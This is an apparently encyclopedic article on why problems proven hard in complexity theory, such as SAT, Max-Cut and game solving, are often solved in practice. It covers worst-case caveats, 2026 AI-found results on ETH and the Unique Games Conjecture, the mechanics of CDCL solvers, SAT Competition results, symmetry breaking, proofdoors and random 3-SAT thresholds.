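# Problems proven hard in theory yet largely solved in practice by AI and solvers

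## What a hardness proof says and what it leaves out

Computational complexity theory classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. Its best-known results show that, for many problems in scheduling, routing, circuit design and game playing, no program can be fast on every input. Some of these results are unconditional, and others rest on an assumption that nearly the whole field accepts. Engineers still run programs on these problems every day and get good answers, often provably the best ones. This is possible because a hardness proof establishes less than the word "intractable" suggests.

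### Problems, classes and reductions

A *problem* is a general question, such as "what is the shortest round trip through all the cities on a map?" An *instance* is that question asked about one particular map. Theorists write $n$ for the size of an instance (here, the number of cities) and ask how the number of steps needed to solve it grows with $n$ in the *worst case*, meaning on the hardest instance of each size. They call growth like $n^2$ or $n^3$ polynomial, which they count as fast, and growth like $2^n$ exponential. On a machine that performs a billion steps per second, an instance of size 100 takes a millisecond at $n^3$ steps and about 40 trillion years at $2^n$.

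The central problem of the theory is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT: given a formula over true-or-false variables, does some setting of the variables make it true? Take

$$(x \lor y) \land (\lnot x \lor z) \land (\lnot x \lor \lnot z) \land (\lnot y \lor \lnot z),$$

where $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and", $\lnot$ means "not", and each bracket is a *clause*. If $x$ is true, the second clause requires $z$ to be true and the third requires it to be false, so $x$ must be false. The first clause then forces $y$ to be true, the fourth forces $z$ to be false, and a glance confirms that this setting satisfies all four. Now add a fifth clause, $(\lnot y \lor z)$. With $y$ true, $z$ would have to be both true and false, and the formula has no solution at all.

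Checking whether a proposed setting satisfies the formula takes one pass through it, but finding a satisfying setting may mean searching through $2^n$ candidates. *P* is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, and *NP* is the class of problems whose proposed solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are equal, and most theorists believe they are not.

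A *reduction* is a fast translation of one problem's instances into another's that preserves the answer. Sudoku reduces to SAT with one variable for each statement of the form "this cell holds this digit", or 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 variables, plus clauses for the rules. In *NP-Complete isn't (always) Hard*, the software writer Hillel Wayne ran the SAT solver Glucose on such a formula with 12,000 clauses, and it finished in a tenth of a second. A SAT *solver* is a general program that takes any SAT instance and searches for a solution or a proof that none exists. Reductions can also show that a problem is hard. If problem A reduces to problem B, a fast algorithm for B would give a fast one for A, so B is at least as hard as A. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that every problem in NP reduces to SAT. A problem to which every NP problem reduces is *NP-hard*, and if it is also in NP, it is *NP-complete*.

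Two larger classes matter for games. *PSPACE* contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. *EXPTIME* contains those it can solve in exponential time. A problem in EXPTIME is *EXPTIME-complete* if every other problem in the class reduces to it, which makes it one of the hardest in the class. Deciding who wins from a given position tends to fall in PSPACE when the rules keep games short. It can be EXPTIME-complete when games may last exponentially many moves, as it is for chess on an $n \times n$ board.

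### Proved outright, or proved on an assumption

EXPTIME-complete problems are unconditionally hard, since it follows from the time hierarchy theorem that no polynomial-time algorithm solves them. The theorem's proof uses a program D that takes the text of any program as input, runs that program on its own text for $2^n$ steps, where $n$ is the length of the text, and then returns the opposite answer. D runs in exponential time. Suppose some polynomial-time program Q always gave the same answer as D. If Q's text were padded with enough blank comment lines, Q would finish on that text within $2^n$ steps and D would return the opposite of Q's answer, so no such Q can exist. D's problem reduces to every EXPTIME-complete problem, so a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them would provide such a Q.

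Nobody has a comparable argument for NP-hard problems. Their hardness rests on P ≠ NP, which remains unproved and would rule out polynomial-time algorithms but not one that takes $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps. At $n = 1{,}000$, that is about three billion steps, which a computer can run in a few seconds. To get sharper bounds, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. They conjectured that for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT, the version of SAT with three entries per clause, takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps. Anthropic counted more than 800 papers that assume ETH or something stronger, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026).

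The hypothesis is false. On October 16, 2026 an internal Claude model found a faster algorithm with no human input, according to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and a model at OpenAI found one the same day. Apart from a polynomial factor, the running time is

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})},$$

which for large enough $n$ drops below $2^{cn}$ whatever the value of $c$. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass followed in November with an elementary proof of 18 pages, which John D. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, describes.

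Refuting ETH changes less than one might expect, as *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, explains. The lower bounds that theorists derived from ETH have lost their support, but they may still be true. The new algorithm also doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip), for which the best exact methods still take roughly $2^n$ steps in the worst case. Translating that problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the saving disappears. Nor does the algorithm disprove P ≠ NP, because its running time still grows faster than any polynomial.

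### Four conditions inside the theorem

A proof that a problem is NP-hard shows that, unless P = NP, no *single* algorithm returns the *exact* answer in polynomial time on *every* instance as instances grow *without bound*. Each italicised term is a condition that a practical user may not need.

If no algorithm is fast and correct on every instance, then each algorithm is slow or wrong on some, but the theorem does not identify which. Wayne gave the SAT solver Glucose a car-sequencing problem, about the order in which cars go down an assembly line, with 48,491 variables and 550,000 clauses. Glucose solved it in 25 seconds. It was still running the next morning on a formula with only 1,019 variables, which Wayne guessed was a disguised factoring problem.

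A *heuristic* is a rule that guides a search or gives an answer without a guarantee on every instance. *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (Hemaspaandra and Williams, 2012) collects results on how rarely a polynomial-time heuristic for an NP-hard problem can err. If such a heuristic errs on only polynomially many inputs of each length, then P = NP. Even a subexponential number of errors would imply things that hardly any theorist believes.

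These limits do not rule out a heuristic that is right on almost every input. A heuristic that errs on $2^{500}$ of the $2^{1000}$ strings of 1,000 bits breaks none of them, yet it errs on a randomly chosen string with probability only $2^{-500}$. Hemaspaandra and Williams also describe a padding trick, which takes any NP-complete problem and requires each input of length $m$ to be followed by $m^2 + 2$ ones. The padded problem is still NP-complete, but among strings of length 994, only those made of a 31-bit input followed by 963 ones can have the answer "yes". A program that always prints "no" is therefore wrong on at most $2^{31}$ of the $2^{994}$ strings.

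Real scheduling problems are not random strings of bits, so a tiny error rate over all strings doesn't show that an algorithm will work well on them. That depends on the *instance distribution*, which is how likely each instance is to occur in practice, and a worst-case theorem contains no information about it. Moshe Vardi complained in *Communications of the ACM* (2014) that worst-case theory therefore gives engineers little guidance. Since the 1990s, theorists have developed alternatives such as smoothed and parameterized analysis.

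The word "single" matters because people choose their algorithm after seeing where the instance came from. The formula at the start of this section has two entries in every clause, and a polynomial-time algorithm exists for formulas of that shape. NP-completeness begins at three entries. Solvers also differ a good deal in what they can handle. Wayne's 1,019-variable formula came from a solver competition, where 4 of 55 entrants solved it in under two hours. The theorem would still apply to all 55 run side by side, since together they form one algorithm that takes 55 times as much computation. But the theorem doesn't rule out fast programs for particular kinds of instances. A firm that schedules one kind of factory only needs a program for that factory's instances, and it can write another when its business changes.

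The phrase "without bound" means that the proof concerns growth as $n$ increases indefinitely. An algorithm that takes $1.01^n$ steps is exponential, and one that takes $n^3$ is polynomial. At $n = 1{,}000$, the exponential algorithm needs about 21,000 steps and the polynomial one needs a billion. The exponential algorithm continues to take fewer steps until $n$ reaches about 2,340, so its faster growth beyond that point doesn't matter to a user whose instances are always smaller.

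Good news about large $n$ can also be irrelevant in practice. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien reports in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm for 3-SAT searches exhaustively through all settings on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number with over 39,000 digits. The result overturned the assumption behind hundreds of papers, but it has changed nothing for people who run SAT solvers, because no computer could store an input on which the new method saves a single step.

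Games are the extreme case. The theorem that chess is EXPTIME-complete concerns boards of every size $n \times n$, but people play on only one, 8 × 8. That game has finitely many positions, so in principle a program could store the right move for each and look it up in a fixed time. The table would be far too big to build, but that follows from the number of chess positions, not from EXPTIME-completeness.

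### Hardness of approximation

A hardness proof may cover only exact solutions, but a delivery company would be happy with a route one percent longer than the shortest. Accepting a small loss makes the difficulty disappear for some problems but not others, and theorists can often say precisely how much loss is enough.

The standard example is Max-Cut, the problem of dividing the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Finding the best division is NP-hard. Tossing a coin for each node cuts half the links on average. Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a much better method in the 1990s. They gave each node an arrow of length 1 that can point in any direction in a many-dimensional space, instead of assigning it to one of two groups. A link between nodes whose arrows form an angle $\theta$ scores $(1 - \cos\theta)/2$, so opposite arrows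 score 1 and identical arrows score 0. Computers can find arrows with the highest total score, to any desired precision, in polynomial time. The highest total is at least as large as the best cut, because every cut corresponds to one way of placing the arrows with the same score.

To turn arrows back into groups, the method slices the space with a random plane through the origin and puts the nodes on each side together. The plane separates two arrows with probability $\theta/\pi$. So the expected cut, compared with the total score, is at worst

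$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{\theta/\pi}{(1-\cos\theta)/2} \approx 0.878,$$

which occurs at an angle of about 134 degrees. On a triangle, the arrows settle 120 degrees apart, each link scores 3/4, and the total is 2.25. Any slice then separates one node from the other two and cuts two links, which is the true optimum.

On every network, the algorithm guarantees an expected cut with at least 87.8% as many links as the best one. For decades, nobody knew whether another polynomial-time algorithm could guarantee 90%. Johan Håstad had proved that guaranteeing anything above 16/17, about 94.1%, is NP-hard, but the range between 87.8% and 94.1% stayed open. Theorists could close it only by assuming the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002.

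A unique game is a set of constraints on pairs of variables, where each variable takes one of a fixed list of values and fixing one variable in a pair determines the other. If some assignment satisfies all the constraints, it is easy to find by guessing one variable's value and working out the values that follow. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes NP-hard once a few constraints may fail. More exactly, he conjectured that for any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ there is a list of values long enough that it is NP-hard to distinguish games where some assignment satisfies a fraction $1 - \varepsilon$ of the constraints from games where none satisfies more than a fraction $\delta$.

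In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture that one of its models had produced, along with a version for the proof checker Lean. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson 2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for years, as saying that it invents "a completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction. The abstracts in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) also describe a proof, which doesn't rely on the conjecture, that guaranteeing any fixed factor above the Goemans–Williamson constant for Max-Cut is NP-hard. For Vertex Cover, the problem of choosing the fewest nodes that touch every link, a simple method never uses more than twice the minimum. A similar proof shows that guaranteeing any fixed factor below two is NP-hard.

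The theoretical limit is now firmer, but no working solver became slower. The 87.8% figure limits what an efficient algorithm can guarantee across all networks. On a particular network, a solver may find a cut of 990 links and also compute, from the arrows or by other means, that no cut exceeds 1,000. That cut is within about one percent of the best, which the theorem does not rule out.

### What "solved in practice" can mean

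A program can meet a user's needs in quite different ways. If a problem has been proven hard, the claim that it is "solved in practice" needs one of four qualifications.

- *Proved optimal.* The program returns an answer and a proof that no better one exists. For a yes-or-no problem like SAT, it returns either a solution or a proof that there is none.
- *Within a known gap of optimal.* The program returns an answer and a proven bound on the best possible one. The difference between the two is the *optimality gap*, 10 links in the Max-Cut example.
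- *Better than people.* The program beats the strongest human players or planners. How far it falls short of perfect play may be unknown.
- *Accurate on the usual inputs.* The program's answers agree with later measurement on most instances from the usual distribution, but an individual answer comes with no proof.

A proof that a solution is optimal, or within a given gap of optimal, holds for that instance regardless of where the instance came from. A program's record of beating people or predicting accurately is evidence only about instances like those in the record, so a program with an excellent record can still fail on other kinds of instances.

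## Satisfiability solvers on industrial problems

Most satisfiability problems that engineers solve start as questions about a chip design, a program or a set of tasks to plan. Engineers translate these questions into formulas because SAT solvers are good enough to make the extra step worthwhile.

### What engineers encode

Suppose a chip designer has a trusted circuit and a faster replacement, and wants to know whether the two always give the same output. The designer feeds both circuits the same inputs and adds a few gates whose output is true only if the two results differ. Engineers call the combined circuit a *miter*. Each gate then becomes a handful of clauses. An AND gate with inputs $u$ and $v$ and output $g$, for example, becomes

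$$(\lnot u \lor \lnot v \lor g) \land (u \lor \lnot g) \land (v \lor \lnot g),$$

which is true exactly when $g$ has the value of "$u$ and $v$". One more clause requires the miter's output to be true. A solution to the formula is an input on which the circuits disagree, and a proof that it has no solution establishes that they agree on every input. For circuits that add two 64-bit numbers there are $2^{128}$ inputs, far too many to test.

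*Bounded model checking* looks for failures in a system that changes over time. Engineers pick a number of steps $k$ and create a separate copy of the system's state variables, $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_k$, for each moment. The formula is

$$I(s_0) \land T(s_0, s_1) \land \cdots \land T(s_{k-1}, s_k) \land \big(B(s_0) \lor \cdots \lor B(s_k)\big),$$

where $I$ describes the permitted starting states, $T$ the permitted steps and $B$ the states that must never occur. A solution is a complete trace of a failure. If there is none, the system is safe for $k$ steps, though it might still fail at step $k+1$. The formula contains $k$ copies of the system's logic, which is one reason why industrial formulas grow so large.

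Henry Kautz and Bart Selman treated planning in much the same way in 1992. Their variables represent facts and actions at each time step, and their clauses require that an action's preconditions hold before it and its effects hold after it. A planner can try $k = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$ time steps until the formula has a solution, which gives a plan with the fewest possible steps.

### Conflict-driven clause learning, step by step

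The solvers that handle these formulas mostly use *conflict-driven clause learning*, or CDCL, which dates from the mid-1990s. Here is a run on a formula with five variables and six clauses:

1. $\lnot c \lor d$
2. $\lnot a \lor \lnot c \lor e$
3. $\lnot d \lor \lnot e$
4. $c \lor d$
5. $c \lor e$
6. $a \lor b$

**Decide.** The solver guesses that $a$ is true. This doesn't force the value of any other variable, so it guesses that $b$ is true, and then that $c$ is true.

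If all but one of a clause's entries are false, the remaining one must be true. When $c$ is true, clause 1 forces $d$ to be true, and when $a$ and $c$ are both true, clause 2 forces $e$ to be true. This step is called *unit propagation*, and it involves no guessing.

**Conflict.** Clause 3 is now false, because $d$ and $e$ are both true.

**Learn.** The solver works out which guesses caused the conflict. It uses the *resolution* rule, by which $(X \lor Y)$ follows from $(X \lor v)$ and $(Y \lor \lnot v)$. Clause 2 forced $e$, so the solver resolves clauses 2 and 3 on $e$ and gets $(\lnot a \lor \lnot c \lor \lnot d)$. Clause 1 forced $d$, so it then resolves with clause 1 on $d$ and gets $(\lnot a \lor \lnot c)$. The solver stops here because only one variable in this clause, $c$, got its value after the latest guess. It stores the result as clause 7.

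Clause 7 doesn't contain $b$, so the guess about $b$ had nothing to do with the conflict. The solver undoes $c$ and $b$ and jumps back to the point where it had guessed only $a$. Clause 7 then forces $c$ to be false, clauses 4 and 5 force $d$ and $e$ to be true, and clause 3 fails again. Resolving clause 3 with clause 5 and then clause 4 produces the single-entry clause $(c)$, which becomes clause 8. Clause 8 depends on no guess, so the solver also undoes $a$.

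Propagation then completes the assignment. Clause 8 makes $c$ true, clause 7 makes $a$ false, clause 1 makes $d$ true, clause 3 makes $e$ false and clause 6 makes $b$ true. All the clauses hold.

On longer runs, the solver **restarts** from time to time, dropping all its guesses but keeping the clauses it has learned. Most solvers first guess values for variables that took part in recent conflicts, so the new search usually follows a different order.

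If the formula had also contained $(a \lor e)$, the final propagation would have reached a contradiction with no guess left to undo. The formula would then have no solution, and the solver's resolution steps would prove this.

### Scale, and what the competition counts

In 2014 Vardi wrote in *Communications of the ACM* that solvers routinely handled industrial formulas with millions of variables. Li, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas*, gave the figure as tens of millions.

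Solver developers compare their programs at the SAT Competition. In 2026, the winner of the sequential track solved 276 inputs, with a limit of 5,000 seconds each. Mallob, a parallel solver, solved 300 on 32 cores with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 301 on 800 cores with a limit of 200 seconds each. It was the only qualified entrant in the 800-core track. These counts come from *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by SAtRes, the research group at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology that develops Mallob.

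The rules in SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* provided for 300 to 600 inputs, so the sequential winner solved between 46% and 92% of them. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best sequential solver solved 327 of that year's 400 inputs, or 82%.

Contestants supply most of the inputs, so neither percentage is a success rate on the formulas that companies generate. According to SAT Competition's *Benchmarks*, each team in the main track had to submit 20 new instances in 2026. At least ten had to take MiniSat, an older solver, more than a minute and the team's own solver less than an hour. In 2025 the organisers combined 184 new submissions with 116 previously unused older ones and 100 from an anniversary collection. They took at most 20 from any participant. For 62 of the 400, they didn't know in advance whether a solution existed.

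This procedure favours formulas near the limit of current solvers, so the formulas get harder as solvers improve. The drop from 327 to 276 therefore isn't evidence that solvers got worse. A rise wouldn't have shown that they had become better at routine work either, since the selection leaves out many formulas that they solve immediately.

The three counts for 2026 show that extra processor time soon brings little benefit. The 32-core limit allows 6.4 times as much processor time per input as the sequential limit, and Mallob solved 24 more inputs under it than the sequential winner did. The 800-core limit allows five times as much as the 32-core limit, but only one more input was solved.

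In the sequential track, an instance counts as solved only if the solver supplies a satisfying assignment or a proof that none exists, which a separate program then checks. Solvers that language models wrote or tuned follow the same rules but compete for separate awards. The 32-core track requires satisfying assignments but not proofs of unsatisfiability. SAtRes also entered a version of Mallob that checks its proofs as it runs, and that version did markedly worse.

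### What resolution cannot do

Everything a CDCL solver learns comes from resolution steps like the ones above. If a formula has no solution, the solver's run therefore amounts to a resolution proof that none exists, and it cannot be shorter than the shortest such proof (Mull, Fremont and Seshia, 2016, *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure*). This holds whatever heuristics the solver uses to choose its guesses and restarts.

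Conversely, if a formula has a short resolution proof, then some sequence of guesses and restarts leads a CDCL solver to a proof at most polynomially longer. In this sense, CDCL is exactly as strong as resolution. *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh, 2026) reports this result from earlier work.

Resolution is weak at counting. Take $n+1$ pigeons and $n$ holes, and let $p_{i,j}$ mean that pigeon $j$ sits in hole $i$. The pigeonhole formula requires every pigeon to have a hole and no two pigeons to share one:

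$$\bigwedge_{j=1}^{n+1} \left( p_{1,j} \lor \cdots \lor p_{n,j} \right) \;\land\; \bigwedge_{i=1}^{n} \; \bigwedge_{j<k} \left( \lnot p_{i,j} \lor \lnot p_{i,k} \right).$$

The pigeonhole formula for ten holes has 110 variables and 561 clauses, which is tiny by industrial standards. A person sees at once that it has no solution, because there are more pigeons than holes. But Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the shortest resolution proof grows exponentially with the number of holes, $n$. His lower bound doesn't depend on P ≠ NP or any other unproven assumption.

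Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved that finding a short resolution proof is also NP-hard, even when one exists. Unless P = NP, no algorithm finds resolution proofs in time polynomial in the length of the shortest one. A solver can therefore fail on a formula either because every resolution proof is long or because its heuristics miss the short ones.

### Symmetry breaking changes the proof system

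The 2026 winners can refute pigeonhole formulas easily, because they don't rely on resolution alone. They use the fact that the holes are interchangeable.

If there were a valid placement of five pigeons in four holes with pigeon 1 in hole 4, swapping the contents of holes 1 and 4 would give another valid placement, with pigeon 1 in hole 1. The solver may therefore add the clause "pigeon 1 is not in hole 4", which might remove some solutions but can't remove all of them.

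Resolution can't justify a step like this. It derives only clauses that are true in every solution, and the new clause might be false in some. The solver needs a rule that permits any clause whose addition leaves at least one solution, if there was one to begin with. Anders, Codel and Heule (2026), in *Orbitopal Fixing in SAT*, use a rule called *substitution redundancy*. A solver may add a clause $C$ to a formula $F$ if it can name a substitution $\omega$, here the swap of two holes, such that

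$$F \land \lnot C \;\vdash_1\; (F \land C)|_{\omega}.$$

The right-hand side is $F \land C$ after the substitution, and $\vdash_1$ means that unit propagation alone can derive it. The substitution $\omega$ therefore turns any solution of $F$ that violates $C$ into one that satisfies both. A checker can verify the step quickly because it needs no search.

Their method, orbitopal fixing, applies this rule repeatedly to produce a triangle of such facts. For five pigeons and four holes, with the holes numbered conveniently, it puts pigeon 1 in hole 1, bars pigeon 2 from holes 3 and 4, and bars pigeon 3 from hole 4. Propagation then forces the remaining placements. Pigeon 2 can't share hole 1, so it goes into hole 2. Pigeon 3 then has to take hole 3 and pigeon 4 hole 4, which leaves no hole for pigeon 5. The solver reaches a contradiction without guessing, and the same happens for any number of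 holes.

Haken's theorem is as true as before, but it no longer limits the solver, since it concerns proofs that use only resolution.

The symmetry-breaking program Satsuma was part of both the sequential winner and Mallob. *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026* (Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mallob uses it. Satsuma finds symmetries, adds clauses with one or two literals and simplifies the formula, then repeats these steps until it finds no more symmetries or reaches a preset limit.

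The gain isn't confined to puzzles, since Anders, Brenner and Rattan (2026) point out in *Satsuma* that symmetries also occur in circuit design. Anders, Codel and Heule (2026) report in *Simplify, Order, Break, Repeat* that this repeated procedure improved the score of the solver CaDiCaL by 22% on the 2025 competition inputs. The score adds up running times and counts each unsolved input as twice the time limit.

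The method works only if the program can find the symmetry. Schreiber and colleagues run Satsuma before the other simplification steps on its branch because those steps eliminate variables, which can obstruct it. A formula may also encode the same contradiction in a way that has no symmetry to exploit.

A solver by Paul Beame and Glenn Sun uses another extension, learning clauses made of parity equations, which specify whether an odd or even number of variables is true. It appears in *LIPIcs, Volume 377* (Ignatiev and Szeider, 2026), the proceedings of the 2026 SAT conference. Beame and Sun tested it on Tseitin formulas, another family that needs exponentially long resolution proofs, and found that its running time seems to grow almost polynomially.

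### Why are industrial formulas easy?

Plain CDCL solves most industrial formulas without these extensions, despite the lower bounds. In his 2014 editorial, which followed a workshop for SAT theorists and solver engineers, Vardi wrote that practitioners "simply shrug at such bounds". He was just as critical of the engineers, who devised heuristics and tried them on benchmarks but couldn't explain why the successful ones worked or why solvers did badly in some areas.

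Researchers have looked for a structural property of industrial formulas that would explain why they are solved so quickly. The ratio of clauses to variables predicts difficulty well for random formulas but not for industrial ones. In *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance*, Zulkoski, Martins and colleagues (2017) compared several better candidates on about 7,000 formulas. They fitted statistical models to the solving times of MapleCOMSPS, which won the main track in 2016. The table gives their results for formulas from applications such as verification. An $R^2$ of 1 means that the model predicts the logarithm of the solving time perfectly, and 0 means that it predicts nothing. The models in the rows from treewidth to community structure also use the numbers of variables and clauses.

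| Properties in the model | Formulas | Adjusted $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers of variables and clauses only | 1,237 | 0.03 |
| Treewidth | 1,180 | 0.05 |
| Weak backdoor | 299 | 0.04 |
| Backdoor with learning and restarts | 420 | 0.14 |
| Backbone (variables with the same value in every solution) | 218 | 0.18 |
| Community structure | 982 | 0.06 |
| Best combination of different kinds | 420 | 0.29 |

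A formula can be represented as a network with a node for each variable and a link between any two variables that share a clause. *Treewidth* measures how far this network is from being a tree, which has treewidth 1. An algorithm can solve a formula of low treewidth piece by piece, in time that is exponential only in the treewidth. However, many industrial formulas have high treewidth and are still easy. Zulkoski and colleagues could compute only upper bounds on treewidth, which averaged 32% of the number of variables. For a formula with 100,000 variables, a bound of that size guarantees a solution only within about $2^{32{,}000}$ steps, which is far too many to explain why the formula is easy. The fast algorithms for low treewidth also work differently from CDCL, so even low treewidth wouldn't necessarily explain CDCL's success.

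A *strong backdoor* is a set of variables for which, under every setting, unit propagation either completes a solution or finds a contradiction. A solver that knew a strong backdoor of 20 variables would need to try at most $2^{20}$ settings, about a million. Zulkoski and colleagues judged it infeasible to compute useful bounds on the size of strong backdoors. A *weak backdoor* needs only one setting that leads to a solution, so only satisfiable formulas have weak backdoors. Earlier work had found weak backdoors containing around 1% of the variables in many industrial formulas. In a formula with a million variables, that is 10,000 variables, and the solver still has to find the right ones and their values. In the table, adding the weak backdoor to the model barely improves on using the numbers of variables and clauses alone.

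People build circuits and programs out of modules, so the variables in the formulas that encode them fall into groups, or communities, with many links inside each group and few between groups. *Modularity* measures this community structure as the share of links inside groups minus the share expected by chance. It averaged 0.75 for the application formulas and 0.14 for random ones, and earlier studies had found that it correlated with solving time.

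Mull and colleagues showed that high modularity doesn't make a formula easy to solve. Take any formula and add a new variable $x$ and a clause $(x \lor y \lor z)$ for every pair $y, z$ of the other variables. Setting $x$ to true satisfies all the new clauses, so they don't affect whether the formula has a solution. Every two variables now share a clause, so the whole formula is one tight community. Make 100 copies, each with its own variables. The result has a modularity of at least 0.99 and has a solution exactly when the original does. A fast algorithm for highly modular formulas would therefore solve every formula quickly.

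The copies are artificial, so Mull and colleagues also studied a generator that other researchers had designed to imitate industrial formulas. It places most clauses at random inside communities and the rest across them. They proved that unsatisfiable formulas from this generator almost always need exponentially long resolution proofs if the number of communities stays below about $n^{1/10}$, where $n$ is the number of variables. That limit is only about 4 for a million variables, but their experiments suggest that the result holds for many more communities. Formulas with high modularity can therefore be hard for CDCL even when they were not designed to be hard.

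Li and colleagues responded by repeatedly splitting each community into smaller ones and measuring the resulting hierarchy. Their model predicted solving time with an $R^2$ of 0.83 on 10,869 formulas, and they identified measures of the hierarchy that rule out the counterexamples of Mull and colleagues. The collection mixed verification formulas with random, cryptographic and puzzle-like ones, so some of the model's accuracy may come from telling the types apart. Li and colleagues did not prove that a good hierarchy guarantees a fast run.

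### Proofdoors

Singh and colleagues instead look for structure in the proof. They suggest that a solver may be able to refute a formula one chunk at a time if it needs to carry only a short summary from each chunk to the next.

Split the clauses of an unsatisfiable formula $F$ into chunks $A_1, \ldots, A_k$. After chunk $j$ comes a summary $I_j$, a set of clauses that contains only variables shared between the chunks so far and the chunks to come. Each summary has to follow from the previous summary and the current chunk, and it has to contradict the chunks that remain. Logicians call such a summary an *interpolant*. The chunks and summaries form a *proofdoor* with parameters $(c, w, s, k)$ if:

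- each summary has at most $c$ clauses;
- each clause of a summary follows from the current chunk and at most $s$ clauses of the previous summary, and the last summary has at most $s$ clauses in all;
- each chunk has pathwidth at most $w$, where *pathwidth* is a stricter relative of treewidth that measures distance from a path;
- there are $k$ chunks.

A formula with $n$ variables and such a proofdoor has a resolution proof of size

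$$O\!\left(n \cdot 3^{\,w+s} \cdot k \cdot c\right).$$

To see why, suppose one clause $C$ of a summary is false. The current chunk and the $s$ clauses it needs then contradict each other, and their combined pathwidth is at most $w+s$. An earlier theorem gives a resolution proof of this contradiction in about $n \cdot 3^{w+s}$ steps. Removing the assumption that $C$ is false turns the proof into a derivation of $C$ of the same size. Each summary has at most $c$ clauses and there are $k$ chunks, which gives the bound.

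Singh and colleagues call a proofdoor *small* if $c$ and $k$ grow at most in proportion to $n$, and $w$ and $s$ at most in proportion to $\log n$. Since $3^{\log_2 n}$ is about $n^{1.58}$, the proof then has polynomial size.

Miters that compare a circuit for the floating-point sum $x + y$ with one for $y + x$ are a realistic family of formulas proven to have small proofdoors. The chunks of the proofdoor follow the data through the circuit, from comparing the exponents to aligning, adding and rounding. Each chunk's summary states that corresponding wires in the two copies carry equal values, and each new equality depends on only a few earlier ones. The whole formula has large pathwidth, so the older width-based explanations don't cover it.

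The size of a proofdoor depends on the choice of chunks. Miters that compare $x \times y$ with $y \times x$ also have small proofdoors if the chunks cut across both multipliers together. If a cut separates one entire multiplier from the rest, the summary must encode multiplication, which takes at least $2^n$ clauses for $n$-bit numbers. Even when the chunks are given, deciding whether a proofdoor with stated parameters exists is NP-hard.

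The theorem that connects proofdoors to CDCL leaves most of the solver's success unexplained. It shows that the solver can refute the formula in polynomial time if it makes the right guesses, restarts after every conflict and never deletes a learned clause. Real solvers choose by heuristics, restart less often and delete clauses to save memory. Singh and colleagues list replacing the right guesses with practical heuristics as an open problem. Their theory also covers only formulas without a solution, and they have established small proofdoors for arithmetic circuits but not for the range of industrial formulas.

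They also proved a limit on any explanation of this kind, which is that no algorithm can decide, for every program that generates unsatisfiable formulas, whether those formulas have polynomial-size resolution proofs. Their argument uses a generator that runs another program for $t$ steps. The generator outputs a trivial contradiction if that program hasn't halted, and a pigeonhole formula of size $t$ if it has. The formulas stay easy exactly when the other program runs forever, which no algorithm can determine in general. A computable test that separates easy families from hard ones may still exist for a particular kind of circuit.

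## Random formulas and where the hard ones lie

Industrial formulas get their structure from the circuits and programs they encode. Random formulas lack this structure, which makes them a useful comparison. Theorists can also calculate properties of random formulas that they could only measure on industrial ones, such as how many solutions to expect and how far apart the solutions are.

### How many clauses are too many?

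Each clause of a random 3-SAT formula contains three different variables chosen at random, each negated independently with probability 1/2. If the formula has $n$ variables and $\alpha n$ clauses, its *density* is $\alpha$, the number of clauses per variable.

A given setting of the variables violates a clause only if all three entries are false, which has probability 1/8. The setting therefore satisfies every clause with probability $(7/8)^{\alpha n}$. There are $2^n$ settings, so the expected number of solutions is

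$$2^n \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{\alpha n},$$

which equals 1 at $\alpha = \ln 2 / \ln(8/7) \approx 5.19$. The probability that a formula has a solution can't exceed the expected number of solutions, so large formulas above this density almost never have one.

Solutions disappear at a much lower density, about 4.267 according to experiments and calculations from statistical physics. At a density of 4.5, formulas with 1,000 variables have about $10^{40}$ solutions on average, yet almost all have none. Rare formulas with an enormous number of solutions account for the whole average.

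Mathematicians needed more than three decades to prove that there is a single critical density. Ehud Friedgut showed in 1999 that the change is abrupt for each large $n$, but his theorem allowed the density at which it happens to keep changing as $n$ grows. *Proof of the satisfiability conjecture for large k* (Ding, Sly and Sun, 2014) ruled this out for clauses with at least $k_0$ entries, where $k_0$ is a large unspecified constant, and showed that the critical density is the one physicists had predicted. The theorem doesn't cover 3-SAT, for which *The Satisfiability Threshold for Non-Uniform Random 2-SAT* (Friedrich and Rothenberger, 2019) gives proven lower and upper bounds of 3.52 and 4.4898.

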